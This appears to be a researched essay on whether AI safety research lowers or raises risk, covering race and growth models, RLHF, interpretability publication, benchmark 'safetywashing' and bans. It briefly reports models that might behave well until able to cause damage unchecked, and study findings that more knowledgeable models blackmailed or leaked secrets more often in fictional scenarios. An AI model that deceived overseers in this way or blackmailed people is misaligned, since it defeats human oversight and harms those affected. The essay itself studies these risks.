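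Offsetting depends on the assumption that the states are holding back their strongest technology because they know it is dangerous. This assumption fits some uses of AI better than others. Companies usually release their strongest models fairly soon after building them, although they may restrict who can use them or what for. If they would release a model anyway, making it safer lowers the risk. Safety work is more likely to backfire for uses that people still avoid, such as letting an AI launch weapons or run a laboratory without supervision. Developers also can't reliably estimate the chance that a new model will cause a disaster. If they overrate a safety technique, they may take on more extra risk than they would in the formal model, where everyone knows the odds.

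### Leaders and desperate laggards

Stafford and colleagues also examined whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to give it much hope of winning, the laggard waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard has a reasonable chance of winning with what it has, it gambles on technology it barely understands. Catching up would then lower the overall risk, because the laggard could deploy equally powerful technology more safely.

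This makes it hard to judge policies that aim to widen a lead. Export controls on computer chips, for example, might leave a rival too far behind to compete, or just far enough behind to become desperate. The model suggests that other countries could sometimes lower the risk by helping either the laggard or the leader. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading it so generally, and think that reducing enmity may work better than changing the gap.

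The findings still hold when the model includes more than two states and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, and they are largely similar when even the highest level of knowledge carries some risk. But in all these versions, states learn at a fixed rate without spending anything, so a state can become safer just by waiting. In AI, knowledge of how to make systems safe depends on how much money and talent developers devote to it. A company that spends the waiting time building an even stronger model may never come to understand the models it has.

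### Can growth pay for safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how a single planner with no rivals would divide a growing economy between consumption and safety. They made no assumptions about policy in their earlier result, that a balanced acceleration of all technology lowers total state risk or leaves it unchanged. Adding safety spending to the model gives a reason to expect the future to actually become safer.

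Let *A* be the level of technology, which sets the most that society could consume, and let *x* be the share it actually consumes. The rest goes on safety, including the income that people give up by not using risky methods of production. The hazard, or yearly chance of an existential catastrophe, is

δ = D × A^α × x^β,

where *D*, α and β are positive constants. Better technology raises the hazard and safety spending lowers it. If β is greater than α, growth can always pay for its own safety. With α = 1 and β = 2, for instance, doubling *A* doubles the hazard if people consume the same share as before. If they keep their old standard of living and spend all the new wealth on safety, *x* halves and the hazard also falls by half.

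A planner won't always make that choice. When people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them and the future that a catastrophe would destroy is worth less, so the planner accepts the danger. As people become richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose. At that stage, the planner spends on safety until

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v.

Here *C* is consumption, *v* is the value of civilisation's future, and γ measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. The left side is the benefit of a small percentage increase in consumption, and the right side is the expected loss from the extra risk it brings. If γ is greater than 1, the left side shrinks towards zero as people become richer, so the hazard must shrink too. With γ = 1.5, people who consume four times as much accept half the hazard, even if *v* stays the same. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard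 doesn't fall fast enough and catastrophe is eventually certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall in risk an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. In their simulation, which starts in 1949, the annual risk of existential catastrophe is about 0.1 per cent in the mid-2020s and peaks at just under 0.2 per cent about 25 years later. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely in the simulation is about 65 per cent. A sudden jump that brings all technology forward by ten years raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

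The simulation also shows how much policymakers would have to devote to safety under the model. In the long run technology grows by 2 per cent a year but consumption by only 0.8 per cent, because the planner puts most of the growth into safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. They think total spending on safety, as they define it, was much higher, but even many times that sum would be a tiny fraction of the world economy.

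Step risks, such as the danger of making a particular discovery, behave differently. Suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time needed for a given set of discoveries but multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ. Without any safety policy, the total risk therefore stays the same if ζ = 1, falls if ζ is smaller and doubles if ζ = 2. Stopping altogether would avoid this kind of risk, but slowing down on the way to the same discoveries might not reduce it.

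Good policy makes speed less dangerous here, particularly when one safety measure covers many experiments. For example, monitoring sewage for new diseases helps protect against outbreaks from every laboratory in a city, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

In a December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business leaders, overstates this result by treating it as a case against slowing down and declaring that risk "is outrun". The same commentary quotes a passage from the revision in which faster growth can increase the risk from making discoveries. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner stated that they were not arguing against regulating risky technologies, because growth lowers risk largely by bringing strict regulation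 sooner.

The optimistic result depends on a planner who responds well to danger and on progress that speeds up evenly, and neither condition fits AI well in 2026. No single planner controls AI, and AI can improve much faster than the laws and institutions that deal with it. A comment in the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* also pointed out that fear of conquest or of losing to a competitor can lead countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Growth may make people more willing to pay for safety, but in a race they may still refuse to do so unless their competitors do too.

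### Adopting slowly in order to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a new technology, such as generative AI, when nobody knows how harmful it will be. In the model, society learns about the harm over time, and some sectors have more to lose than others. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, typically starting slowly and then speeding up.

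A simplified example shows why adoption can start slowly and then speed up. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a technology has a serious hidden flaw, and that a flaw, if present, has about an 18 per cent chance of coming to light each year. If five years pass without trouble, the chance that the flaw exists falls to about 27 per cent. After ten such years, it is 12 per cent. Suppose also that each sector adopts the technology when the expected harm is less than the gain. At the start, a sector adopts only if the flaw would do less than twice as much harm as the technology does good. The limit rises to 3.7 times after five years and 8.4 times after ten. Because the limit rises at an increasing rate, adoption also speeds up if sectors are spread evenly by how much they could lose. An office might adopt AI at once to draft letters, while a power grid operator might wait.

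Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster technological progress is a reason to adopt a technology later when its potential harm is large and grows in proportion to its productivity. Faster growth then increases what society could lose as well as what it could gain, so waiting for more information becomes more valuable. Their 2023 working paper did not include the condition that the harm be large.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies that don't pay for all the harm they cause adopt a new technology too quickly. A regulation that applies equally to every sector helps but generally can't achieve the best outcome, because the right time to adopt differs between sectors. The economist Joshua Gans, by contrast, finds that under uncertainty, making companies liable for harm after it happens works better in many scenarios than restricting them beforehand.

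Both approaches work best when harm shows itself early and society can recover from it. Many harms from AI in 2026 fit this description, including fraud, faulty medical advice and insecure computer code, and people can watch what happens in one sector before going further in another. But ten years without serious harm would be little evidence of safety if an AI behaves well only while it is too weak to get away with anything else. Liability is also limited in such cases, because a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, and an extinction would leave no one to compensate.

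## How can one tell which research lowers risk?

Informed people disagree about whether a given technology reduces or increases risk, yet the models of races and growth treat safety and capability as separate quantities, as if it were clear which research adds to which. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) doubts that the category of risk-reducing technology is clear enough to be useful. When he discussed ambiguous examples with people, many said the examples were not ambiguous but gave opposite answers. Funders increasingly choose projects based on such judgements, so a poor definition could lead them to create more problems than they solve.

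### Is the category too ambiguous?

A second-strike force is a set of nuclear weapons, such as missiles on submarines, that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. It can devastate another country, but its purpose is to deter attacks. Nielsen thinks the balance between its danger and its deterrent benefit depends on details such as the owner's military doctrine and how easily the owner could use the same weapons to strike first.

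Many analysts thought the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s, nicknamed "Star Wars", would make nuclear war more likely even though it looks plainly defensive, because a country that no longer fears retaliation is freer to attack, and a rival that expects this may act rashly. An imperfect shield helps a country much more if it strikes first than if it waits. Suppose the shield stops 90 per cent of incoming warheads and the rival has 1,000. If the rival launches them all, 100 get through. But if the shielded country strikes first and destroys 900 of them, only 10 get through in reply.

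A brain-computer interface, which links a person's brain directly to a machine, might improve people's thinking enough for them to keep up with advanced AI. It might also let a company or government influence what people think. Nielsen expects the outcome to depend on choices that engineers make early, such as who owns the device, how secure it is and whether its software is open. If so, a funder has to judge particular designs rather than brain-computer interfaces as a whole.

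An attacker could even use vaccines to protect his own side before spreading a disease, though Nielsen still considers them clearly protective on balance. He is less persuasive about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which he says Bostrom calls dangerous and others see as a remedy for climate change. But in the passage Nielsen quotes, Bostrom warns only against forms that would let individuals drastically change the climate on their own, which many supporters would also oppose.

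Superintelligence is the most awkward example, because Bostrom listed it in 2002 among the technologies especially worth promoting, and Nielsen suspects that few people would still do so. He wonders whether the classification follows public worry, since many people in 2002 feared nanotechnology and fewer feared superintelligence. Bostrom described the dangers of superintelligence in the same paper, so the change was mostly in how much weight people gave them. Nielsen points out that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. But he has come to think it plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop enough protective technology, so he hasn't settled the question.

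Nielsen concedes that some cases are clear, such as fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft. His objection is strongest for new technologies whose long-run effects depend on how other people respond.

### When can people foresee the effects?

Forecasts by insiders have a poor record. The writer Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, whether the weapon would make war more terrible, and Maxim answered that it would make war impossible. Maxim had a reason to think well of his own invention, but even Soviet censors, whose job was to spot military secrets, missed one when they approved Ufimtsev's research on stealth for publication.

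Sandberg uses both stories but replies that judgements can be unreliable in general and still be sound in particular cases. It is fairly obvious, for example, that solar power is good on balance and that a new poison that lingers in the environment is bad. The dangers he considers foreseeable include experiments that make a virus spread more easily and the loss of genetic privacy as reading DNA gets steadily cheaper.

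He adds that a technological remedy is more likely to work when people agree on how to measure its success. The missile shield fails this test because its effect on the risk of war depends on how a rival government responds, even though engineers can count the missiles it stops. AI safety techniques often have the same problem, because a technique that makes a model behave better can also make it easier to sell.

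### Did human feedback make AI safer or just more useful?

The best-known dispute of this kind is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies used to train GPT-4, Claude and other leading language models. People first compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

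1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A lead of two points therefore means an 88 per cent chance. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that it produces answers with high scores.

The case for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as safety research is that it can teach a language model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Without such training, a model continues whatever text it receives and may help with a crime as readily as with a recipe. *R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this family of methods as effective against known risks, but expensive, brittle and poor at handling unanticipated ones.

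Paul Christiano, who led the first work on the method in 2017, had a longer-term purpose. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* quotes him describing the method as a "basic solution" that would help researchers move on to harder alignment problems. One of these is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge questions too difficult to answer alone.

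The case against RLHF is that it turned language models into products. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant called ChatGPT by far the most successful AI product up to that time and thought it could plausibly account for $10 billion of investment. Someone in the same exchange guessed that all AI investment in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make the $10 billion 2 to 5 per cent of the total. RLHF would be responsible for only part of that, because ChatGPT also ran on a much stronger model than earlier chatbots, and a commenter thought weak models had been the main problem with those. But the first wave of investment may have attracted more, which a share of one year's total wouldn't capture.

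A reply to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that ChatGPT would have appeared without the safety researchers. John Schulman, whose team the commenter credits with building it, already specialised in reinforcement learning and would have tried RLHF or something equally good. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the safety researchers sped up AI, but it also reduces their credit for making AI safer. If a product team would have invented the same technique a year later, the safety researchers are responsible for one year of its benefits and harms.

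In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) stood by his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 and found the arguments that this work had done more harm than good unpersuasive. But he wrote that RLHF research is not automatically beneficial and that people should stop vaguely equating progress in RLHF with progress in alignment. He also expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble, partly because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI's actions, and partly because an AI might behave well until it could do damage faster than anyone could respond.

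This seems a better defence of the early work than of later refinements. Researchers could hardly study how RLHF fails, or build debate on top of it, until somebody had made it work. Once companies needed it for their products, they had a strong incentive to improve it themselves, and safety researchers could do more by working on the problems it leaves unsolved.

### Should researchers publish what they learn about models?

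Interpretability research, especially the "mechanistic" kind that traces behaviour to particular parts of a network, raises a similar question before any product exists. Publishing the findings lets other safety researchers check and build on them, but capability researchers can read them too.

In 2023 this worry led to a debate on alignment research forums. One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* did not think interpretability was especially likely to raise capabilities, and would withhold a result only if there was a specific reason to suspect that it would. The commenter compared this to nuclear physics, where scientists who foresaw a bomb kept quiet about a material for slowing neutrons, and thought that being suspicious of a whole field would prevent too much useful work.

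The opposing argument is that even if a finding is equally useful for understanding models and for improving them, more people will use it to improve them. A commenter elsewhere in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* reasoned that people seem to find improving a model easier than understanding one, and that far more people are paid to improve models. The commenter preferred to share research at workshops with chosen guests. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* takes a similar position, though it praises the field and claims only that there is a real trade-off that might justify secrecy. It favours a network of researchers at different organisations who promise not to use what they learn to build stronger models.

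Selective sharing makes most sense for findings about frontier models. Explaining a puzzling pattern in a tiny network that does arithmetic is unlikely to help anyone build a better commercial system soon. Sharing such work only with selected people would mainly slow down students and independent researchers, who are unlikely to be selected.

### Measuring safety and capability together

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) distrust verbal arguments of this sort. In *Safetywashing*, they wrote out plausible arguments on both sides for most areas of safety research, then measured whether models' scores on safety tests rise with general ability.

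They began with a table of how each model did on 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. After putting every benchmark on the same scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the results that varied most from model to model. A model's capability score is

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where each *z* is its rescaled result on one benchmark and each *w* is the weight of that benchmark. This single number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among the 26 chat models in the study. Among base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants, it accounted for 78 per cent.

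Ren and colleagues then ranked the chat models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. The researchers called any correlation below 0.40 low. In the table, a higher score on a test always means a safer model.

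| What the safety test covers | Benchmarks | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena | 0.79 and 0.62 |
| Recognising everyday moral judgements | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Avoiding social bias | BBQ Ambiguous, CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval | −0.37 to 0.33 |
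| Not repeating common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Hard questions for research on supervising AI | GPQA, QuALITY | 0.78 and 0.89 |
| Coping with misleading or altered text | ANLI, AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Resisting prompts that try to defeat refusals | Three kinds of jailbreak | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.88 to −0.81 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company could therefore raise its scores on them by training a larger model and advertise the improvement as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting a version of the BBQ bias test whose scores have a 0.77 correlation with capability. The test's designers had included that version only as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that reveal bias.

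The choice of formula can produce this problem by itself. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model is right with probability *p* and always claims confidence *c*, its score in the simplest version is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p).

A model that is right 95 per cent of the time but always states 100 per cent confidence gets a Brier score of 0.05. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent confidence gets a worse score, 0.24, even though its confidence matches its accuracy exactly. When Ren and colleagues compared language models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for Brier scores and 0.20 for a measure based only on the gap between *p* and *c*.

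When scores on a safety test track capability, Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers work on something else, because larger models will probably solve the problem anyway. That is good advice only if the improvement arrives in time to prevent accidents. A high correlation between safety scores and capability across models also doesn't show that a particular technique is useless, since the technique might make one model much more truthful while leaving its other abilities unchanged. Ren and colleagues accept this, but expect that once such a test becomes popular, developers will raise their scores by building more capable models, which is easier.

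A low correlation with capabilities doesn't make a safety test good, as the study acknowledges, since a test that produced random numbers would also have one. And a rising safety score doesn't mean that overall risk is falling, since more capable models in the study repeated fewer misconceptions but knew more about weapons.

Ren and colleagues go too far when they conclude that alignment theory is counterproductive. Their two alignment benchmarks measure which answers people like. Alignment theorists worry mainly about what an AI does when nobody can check its work, which neither benchmark is designed to measure.

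### Do newer models show the same pattern?

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with scores on capability benchmarks than with scores on other benchmarks with the same label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. The main findings held separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after it.

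A test can measure the wrong thing. In one question from BBQ, a test of bias, the model is told that Maria and John often exercise together and must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on the reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

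The safety tests also gave conflicting results, even when they were meant to measure the same thing. This is a problem for proposals to make safety advance at the same rate as capability. Sun and colleagues, for example, adopt a rule that the two should rise together along a 45-degree line, and show that leading models of 2025 score higher on capability than on safety. But the angle of such a line depends on which tests go into each score and how the scales are set, so a gap between the scores doesn't show how dangerous a model is.

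AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, need tests of what they do as well as what they say. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four such tests with up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. The headline measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the fraction of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results.

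Another test, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt to do harm as safe, so an incompetent model can appear safe. A developer who relied on that score might conclude that a model had become less safe when it had only become more competent.

Wang and colleagues also compared general knowledge with behaviour outside the four tests. More knowledgeable models completed more ordinary tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. But they were somewhat more likely to commit blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, where the correlation between knowledge and safety was −0.44. With 40 models, this second correlation weakened to −0.16, though the data were insufficient to tell whether the difference was real. Models with similar knowledge differed in safety depending on who made them. This fits the idea that developers' choices matter but doesn't prove it.

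The researchers call their analysis exploratory, and its results can change as more models are added. With seven models, they saw a strong trade-off between two of the safety tests (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models. Their main group of models also predates the strongest agents of 2026. The general warning from *Safetywashing* has held up fairly well, but a correlation from 2024 may no longer hold for newer models.

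### Comparing the effects of a project

Without perfect measurements, a funder can still estimate a project's effects on protection and on dangerous capability separately, comparing each with what would have happened without the project. Suppose the project brings a protective method forward by 12 months and a dangerous capability forward by three. The gap between danger and protection then shrinks by nine months, but governments have three fewer months to prepare for the capability.

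What would have happened anyway can completely change the answer. If another team would have published the same method two months later, neither *s* nor *c* can be much more than two. If a company would have found the method just as soon but kept it secret for use in its products, publishing does little to speed up the company, but it gives safety researchers elsewhere a method they would not have had. Somebody else would have done the work in both cases, so a researcher who makes that argument should say who would have done it and how they would have used the result.

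A team can measure some of these effects by applying its technique to one fixed model and running capability and safety tests before and after. It should use several safety tests and check that a program that always gives the same answer can't score well on them. Benchmarks don't measure whether a technique will attract investors, so the team also needs to ask who would pay for the result. Where *c* is very uncertain, changing the plan may help more than improving the estimate. To take an invented example, suppose publishing a finding openly would yield ten months of protection and eight of capability. Sharing it with only a few safety teams might keep seven months of protection and cut the capability gain to one. Teams should therefore consider limited sharing as well as full publication and secrecy.

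Someone other than the researchers should check the estimates. Ren and colleagues point out that grant applicants have a reason to describe capability research as safety research, and that work by well-known safety teams gets the label almost automatically. Nielsen recommends independent assessments from people with different backgrounds, possibly including prediction markets, where people bet on future events. He also wants funders to repeat the assessments regularly, because a technology's effects change as people find new uses for it.

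A single assessment can miss harms that appear later. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which is poisonous if it leaks. Manufacturers replaced it with chlorofluorocarbons, which were safer for people in the kitchen but damaged the ozone layer. Nielsen argues that markets are good at correcting dangers that quickly and visibly harm customers, as when manufacturers learned from the crashes of the first commercial jet airliner, the Comet. Markets are much worse at correcting harms that are slow, widely spread or fall on other people. A reassessment of an AI technique should therefore look beyond customers' complaints. It should also come before each new release of findings, because a published result can't be taken back.

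## Can the order of technological progress be chosen?

Knowing which research lowers risk would help little if technologies arrived in a fixed order regardless of what people funded. Scholars have long disagreed about how fixed the order is. Most of their evidence comes from older inventions such as mills, light bulbs and weapons, so it applies to AI only where AI resembles them.

### What the completion conjecture leaves open

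The technology completion conjecture, that continued research will eventually yield every important capability, does not imply that nobody can change the order in which technologies arrive. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) limited the conjecture to "important basic capabilities", which people can often get from more than one kind of machine.

*Technological inevitability* (2008) uses the failure of Betamax, a home video format, to argue against inevitability. But people could still record television on the rival format, VHS, so the capability arrived anyway. A real counterexample would be an important capability that people could never achieve, or never got round to developing, even though research continued.

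Bostrom accepts that funding can bring some capabilities sooner. He expects neglected ones to come later, either by an indirect route or once general progress has made them so easy that a tiny effort is enough. The conjecture therefore does not specify when technologies will arrive, and two that both arrive eventually could do so in either order.

No observation could refute the conjecture while research continues, because a missing capability might still be developed. This makes it a poor guide to what people can achieve in the next twenty years. It matters more to anyone who hopes to permanently prevent a deadly technology. Sandberg thinks the danger from such technologies is a good reason to coordinate to try to make the conjecture false.

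### Evidence for a fixed sequence

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) argued that technology advances along one main path, on which steam mills had to follow hand mills. One constraint is knowledge, which is why nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Another is practical skill. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one needed large, accurately made iron cylinders. James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston in the eighteenth century. Many other industries also had to be able to supply parts and adapt to the new machine.

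Heilbroner is convincing where one technology is a component of another. The telegraph could not have come before people could use electricity. But his argument doesn't establish an order for technologies that don't need each other, such as inoculation and ocean-going ships. He also conceded that one stage following another doesn't prove that the order was necessary.

He also cited simultaneous invention as evidence. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions made independently by several people at about the same time. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 examples, according to an essay reproduced on the blog (Roughly) Daily. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, for instance, both patented light bulbs in 1880. Merton considered discoveries "virtually inevitable" in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, once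 the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are working on the problem. Kelly (2010) went further in *Convergence*, suggesting that if history ran again, very similar inventions would appear in a very similar order.

The essay on (Roughly) Daily points out that a long list of examples doesn't show how common simultaneous invention is. Even if it is common, chance could still affect which inventions appear in a given period. Suppose the number of people who independently make a given invention in that period follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting chance events, with an average of λ. The chance that nobody makes it is then e^−λ. If half of the inventions that do appear have more than one inventor, λ is about 1.26, and 28 per cent of the inventions that were equally ready to be made don't appear in that period.

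Simultaneous invention is also better evidence about individual inventors than about funders. Without Edison, the world would still have had Swan's bulb. But both men worked in rich industrial countries where people wanted better lighting, and both could draw on the same science. Merton's conditions include the attention of many investigators, which governments and foundations can redirect. So his evidence suggests that one researcher quitting a dangerous field will change little, but it doesn't show the same about moving the field's whole budget.

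### How competition limits the choice

Allan Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on whether people control technological change, attributes the broad patterns to competition. In his account, people can ignore a new technology as long as nobody uses it against them. Once one group gains a military or economic advantage from it, the others must adopt it or risk losing resources to that group. Dafoe discussed this explanation in 2025 with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

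Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose rulers brought firearm production under central control in the seventeenth century and paid gunsmiths not to make guns. Japanese gunsmiths kept making some matchlocks, so Dafoe exaggerates when he says the technology was forgotten. Still, Japan did without modern weapons for about two centuries. In 1853 an American fleet arrived with steamships and powerful cannon to demand trade, and within a generation Japan was modernising as fast as it could.

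Competition makes useful weapons hard to avoid forever, but it doesn't make every technology inevitable or determine when one will arrive. A group is freer to reject a technology when it faces little competition, as Japan did when the sea isolated it from rivals, or when the technology gives nobody much of an advantage. Safety measures are therefore more likely to survive competition if they put their users at little disadvantage, which is another reason to reduce that disadvantage.

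### Early leads and late inventions

Path dependence, the lasting effect of early choices on later technology, is a reason to think small pushes can matter. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard became standard largely because it came early. Typists learned it, so offices bought machines that typists could already use, and the supposedly faster Dvorak layout of the 1930s never caught on.

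Brian Arthur, an economist, published a mathematical model of this process in 1989. In a simplified version, half the buyers prefer technology A by 3.5 points and half prefer technology B by the same amount. Each earlier buyer of a technology also makes it worth one point more to the next buyer. Once either technology is four buyers ahead, everyone chooses it. If the two kinds of buyer arrive in random order, the chance that A wins is

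(lead + 4) / 8,

where the lead is the number of A's buyers minus the number of B's. A funder who buys two copies of A before anyone else arrives raises A's chance from 50 to 75 per cent. But if B is already 14 buyers ahead, the funder must buy 11 copies of A before any ordinary buyer will choose it again.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard example in 1990. They found that the wartime Navy study favouring Dvorak was badly designed, and that August Dvorak, who held the patent, may have been involved in it. A government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak. If Dvorak is hardly better, QWERTY's survival isn't evidence that the market chose badly. Their criticism weakens the best-known example of path dependence but doesn't refute Arthur's model, which requires only that users gain from choosing what others chose. Dafoe also thinks people often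 exaggerate path dependence, because a technology's costs and benefits usually matter more than early decisions.

Some inventions came long after people could have made them. Luggage with built-in wheels became a commercial product only in the 1970s, although wheels and suitcases were both much older. Sandberg calls such neglected ideas "sleeping beauties" and gives the example of semaphore, which sends messages over long distances with visible signals. If an invention is late only because people neglected it, a funder can make it arrive sooner.

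When an invention comes late, it is easy to blame a lack of attention when the cause was a missing component. A writer on The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, notes that people thought a threshing machine was possible and desirable by the early 1600s. Inventors made several attempts in the 1700s, but these didn't catch on, partly because the machines were unreliable. Another post on the blog argues that an impractical prototype shouldn't count as an invention.

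Experts can disagree about which kind of delay held a technology back. Charles Babbage began designing his mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and Heilbroner called it a machine born too soon. Sandberg thinks workshops of the time could probably have made its parts accurately enough. If he is right, more money and better management might have produced it in Babbage's lifetime.

### What bans have achieved

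Sandberg's history of bans contains many partial successes.

| Technology | Restriction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Controls on materials and components, and political pressure | Basic knowledge spread, but few countries built weapons |
| Human cloning | Bans in most countries | The bans held, mainly because demand was very low |
| Online gambling in the United States | A 2006 law that stopped banks from processing payments | The market stayed small until states began to legalise it |
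| Embryonic stem cells | A 1996 US ban on federal funding for research that harms embryos | Private donors and some states paid for the research |
| Recreational drugs | Bans in most countries | Drug use stayed widespread, but scientific research fell sharply |

He concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities or its use is obvious, when few people want it, and when a single authority decides on and enforces the ban. Bans tend to fail when many parties are involved, and when people have strong reasons to want the technology and can develop it cheaply and out of sight.

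Blinding lasers met enough of these conditions. Few armies were eager to blind enemy soldiers permanently, and the victims' injuries would have revealed the weapon's use. The Red Cross said the 1995 protocol was the first since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets to prohibit a weapon before it was used in battle. But lasers are cheap and widely available, so low demand probably mattered more than any difficulty in making them into weapons. States have also partly avoided the ban by developing lasers that temporarily dazzle people or blind equipment.

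Encryption was much harder to control. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption because it worried about crime and national security. But businesses wanted encryption for online trade, and anyone could copy the software. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned it. The government had dropped most of the controls by 2000.

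The history of drug bans is a warning that a badly designed ban can slow research into protection more than it slows misuse, because scientists usually need funding and obey the law, while criminals are already breaking it. But Nielsen compares imperfect bans to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He also thinks public opposition delayed some kinds of nuclear power, without a direct ban, by making them too expensive to develop.

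### Why control often comes too late

In 1980 the technology scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that affects almost any attempt to steer technology. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say how it should change. By the time people understand the effects, companies have invested and users have formed habits, so changes are slow and expensive. American cities that spread out around the car, for example, are now hard to rebuild for pedestrians.

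Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct later. Dafoe similarly suggests asking, before a large investment, whether it will make another path harder to choose.

AI fits the dilemma well in one respect. A government could have restricted the small field of AI research fairly easily in 2010, but it would have had little idea which methods to restrict. In 2026 the risks are clearer, but the companies are far richer. On the other hand, developers replace their models every year or two, far more often than a city can be rebuilt, and each new generation gives them and their regulators another chance to change course.

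### How steerable is AI?

The supply of advanced chips is the best opportunity for control. The Dutch company ASML has an effective monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips with light. Nielsen notes that the United States pressed ASML in 2018 to restrict sales to China, and that similar restrictions were still in place in 2024. People in the industry told him that ASML's lead is surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks catching up could take well over a decade. Controlling the chip supply resembles controlling nuclear materials, where a few suppliers matter more than the spread of knowledge.

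Slowing the supply of chips also slows safety research, because safety researchers need chips. To change the order of progress, governments would have to combine chip controls with rules on how the chips are used, or reserve some chips for protective work.

The high cost of training a frontier model also helps regulators, since only a few companies and governments can pay for it and the data centres are hard to hide. But Nielsen points out that tiny teams can often outperform a frontier system a few years after its release. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability halved every year, a model that costs $1 billion to train now would cost about $1 million in ten years, and controlling the largest data centres would no longer be enough.

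Algorithms, like encryption, are hard to control because researchers can publish them, rediscover them or take them to a new employer. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are even harder to control because users don't have to repeat the training. The developer can't recall the copies, even if a newer closed model is much better.

Demand is the greatest obstacle to a ban on AI. Companies expect to profit from AI and armed forces expect it to give them an advantage, whereas cloning and blinding lasers were unpopular, which made them easier to ban. Rules that allow a product but require safeguards are easier to maintain than a ban, because companies can obey them and still sell the product. Governments can also make safer options more attractive with subsidies, as they did with solar power.

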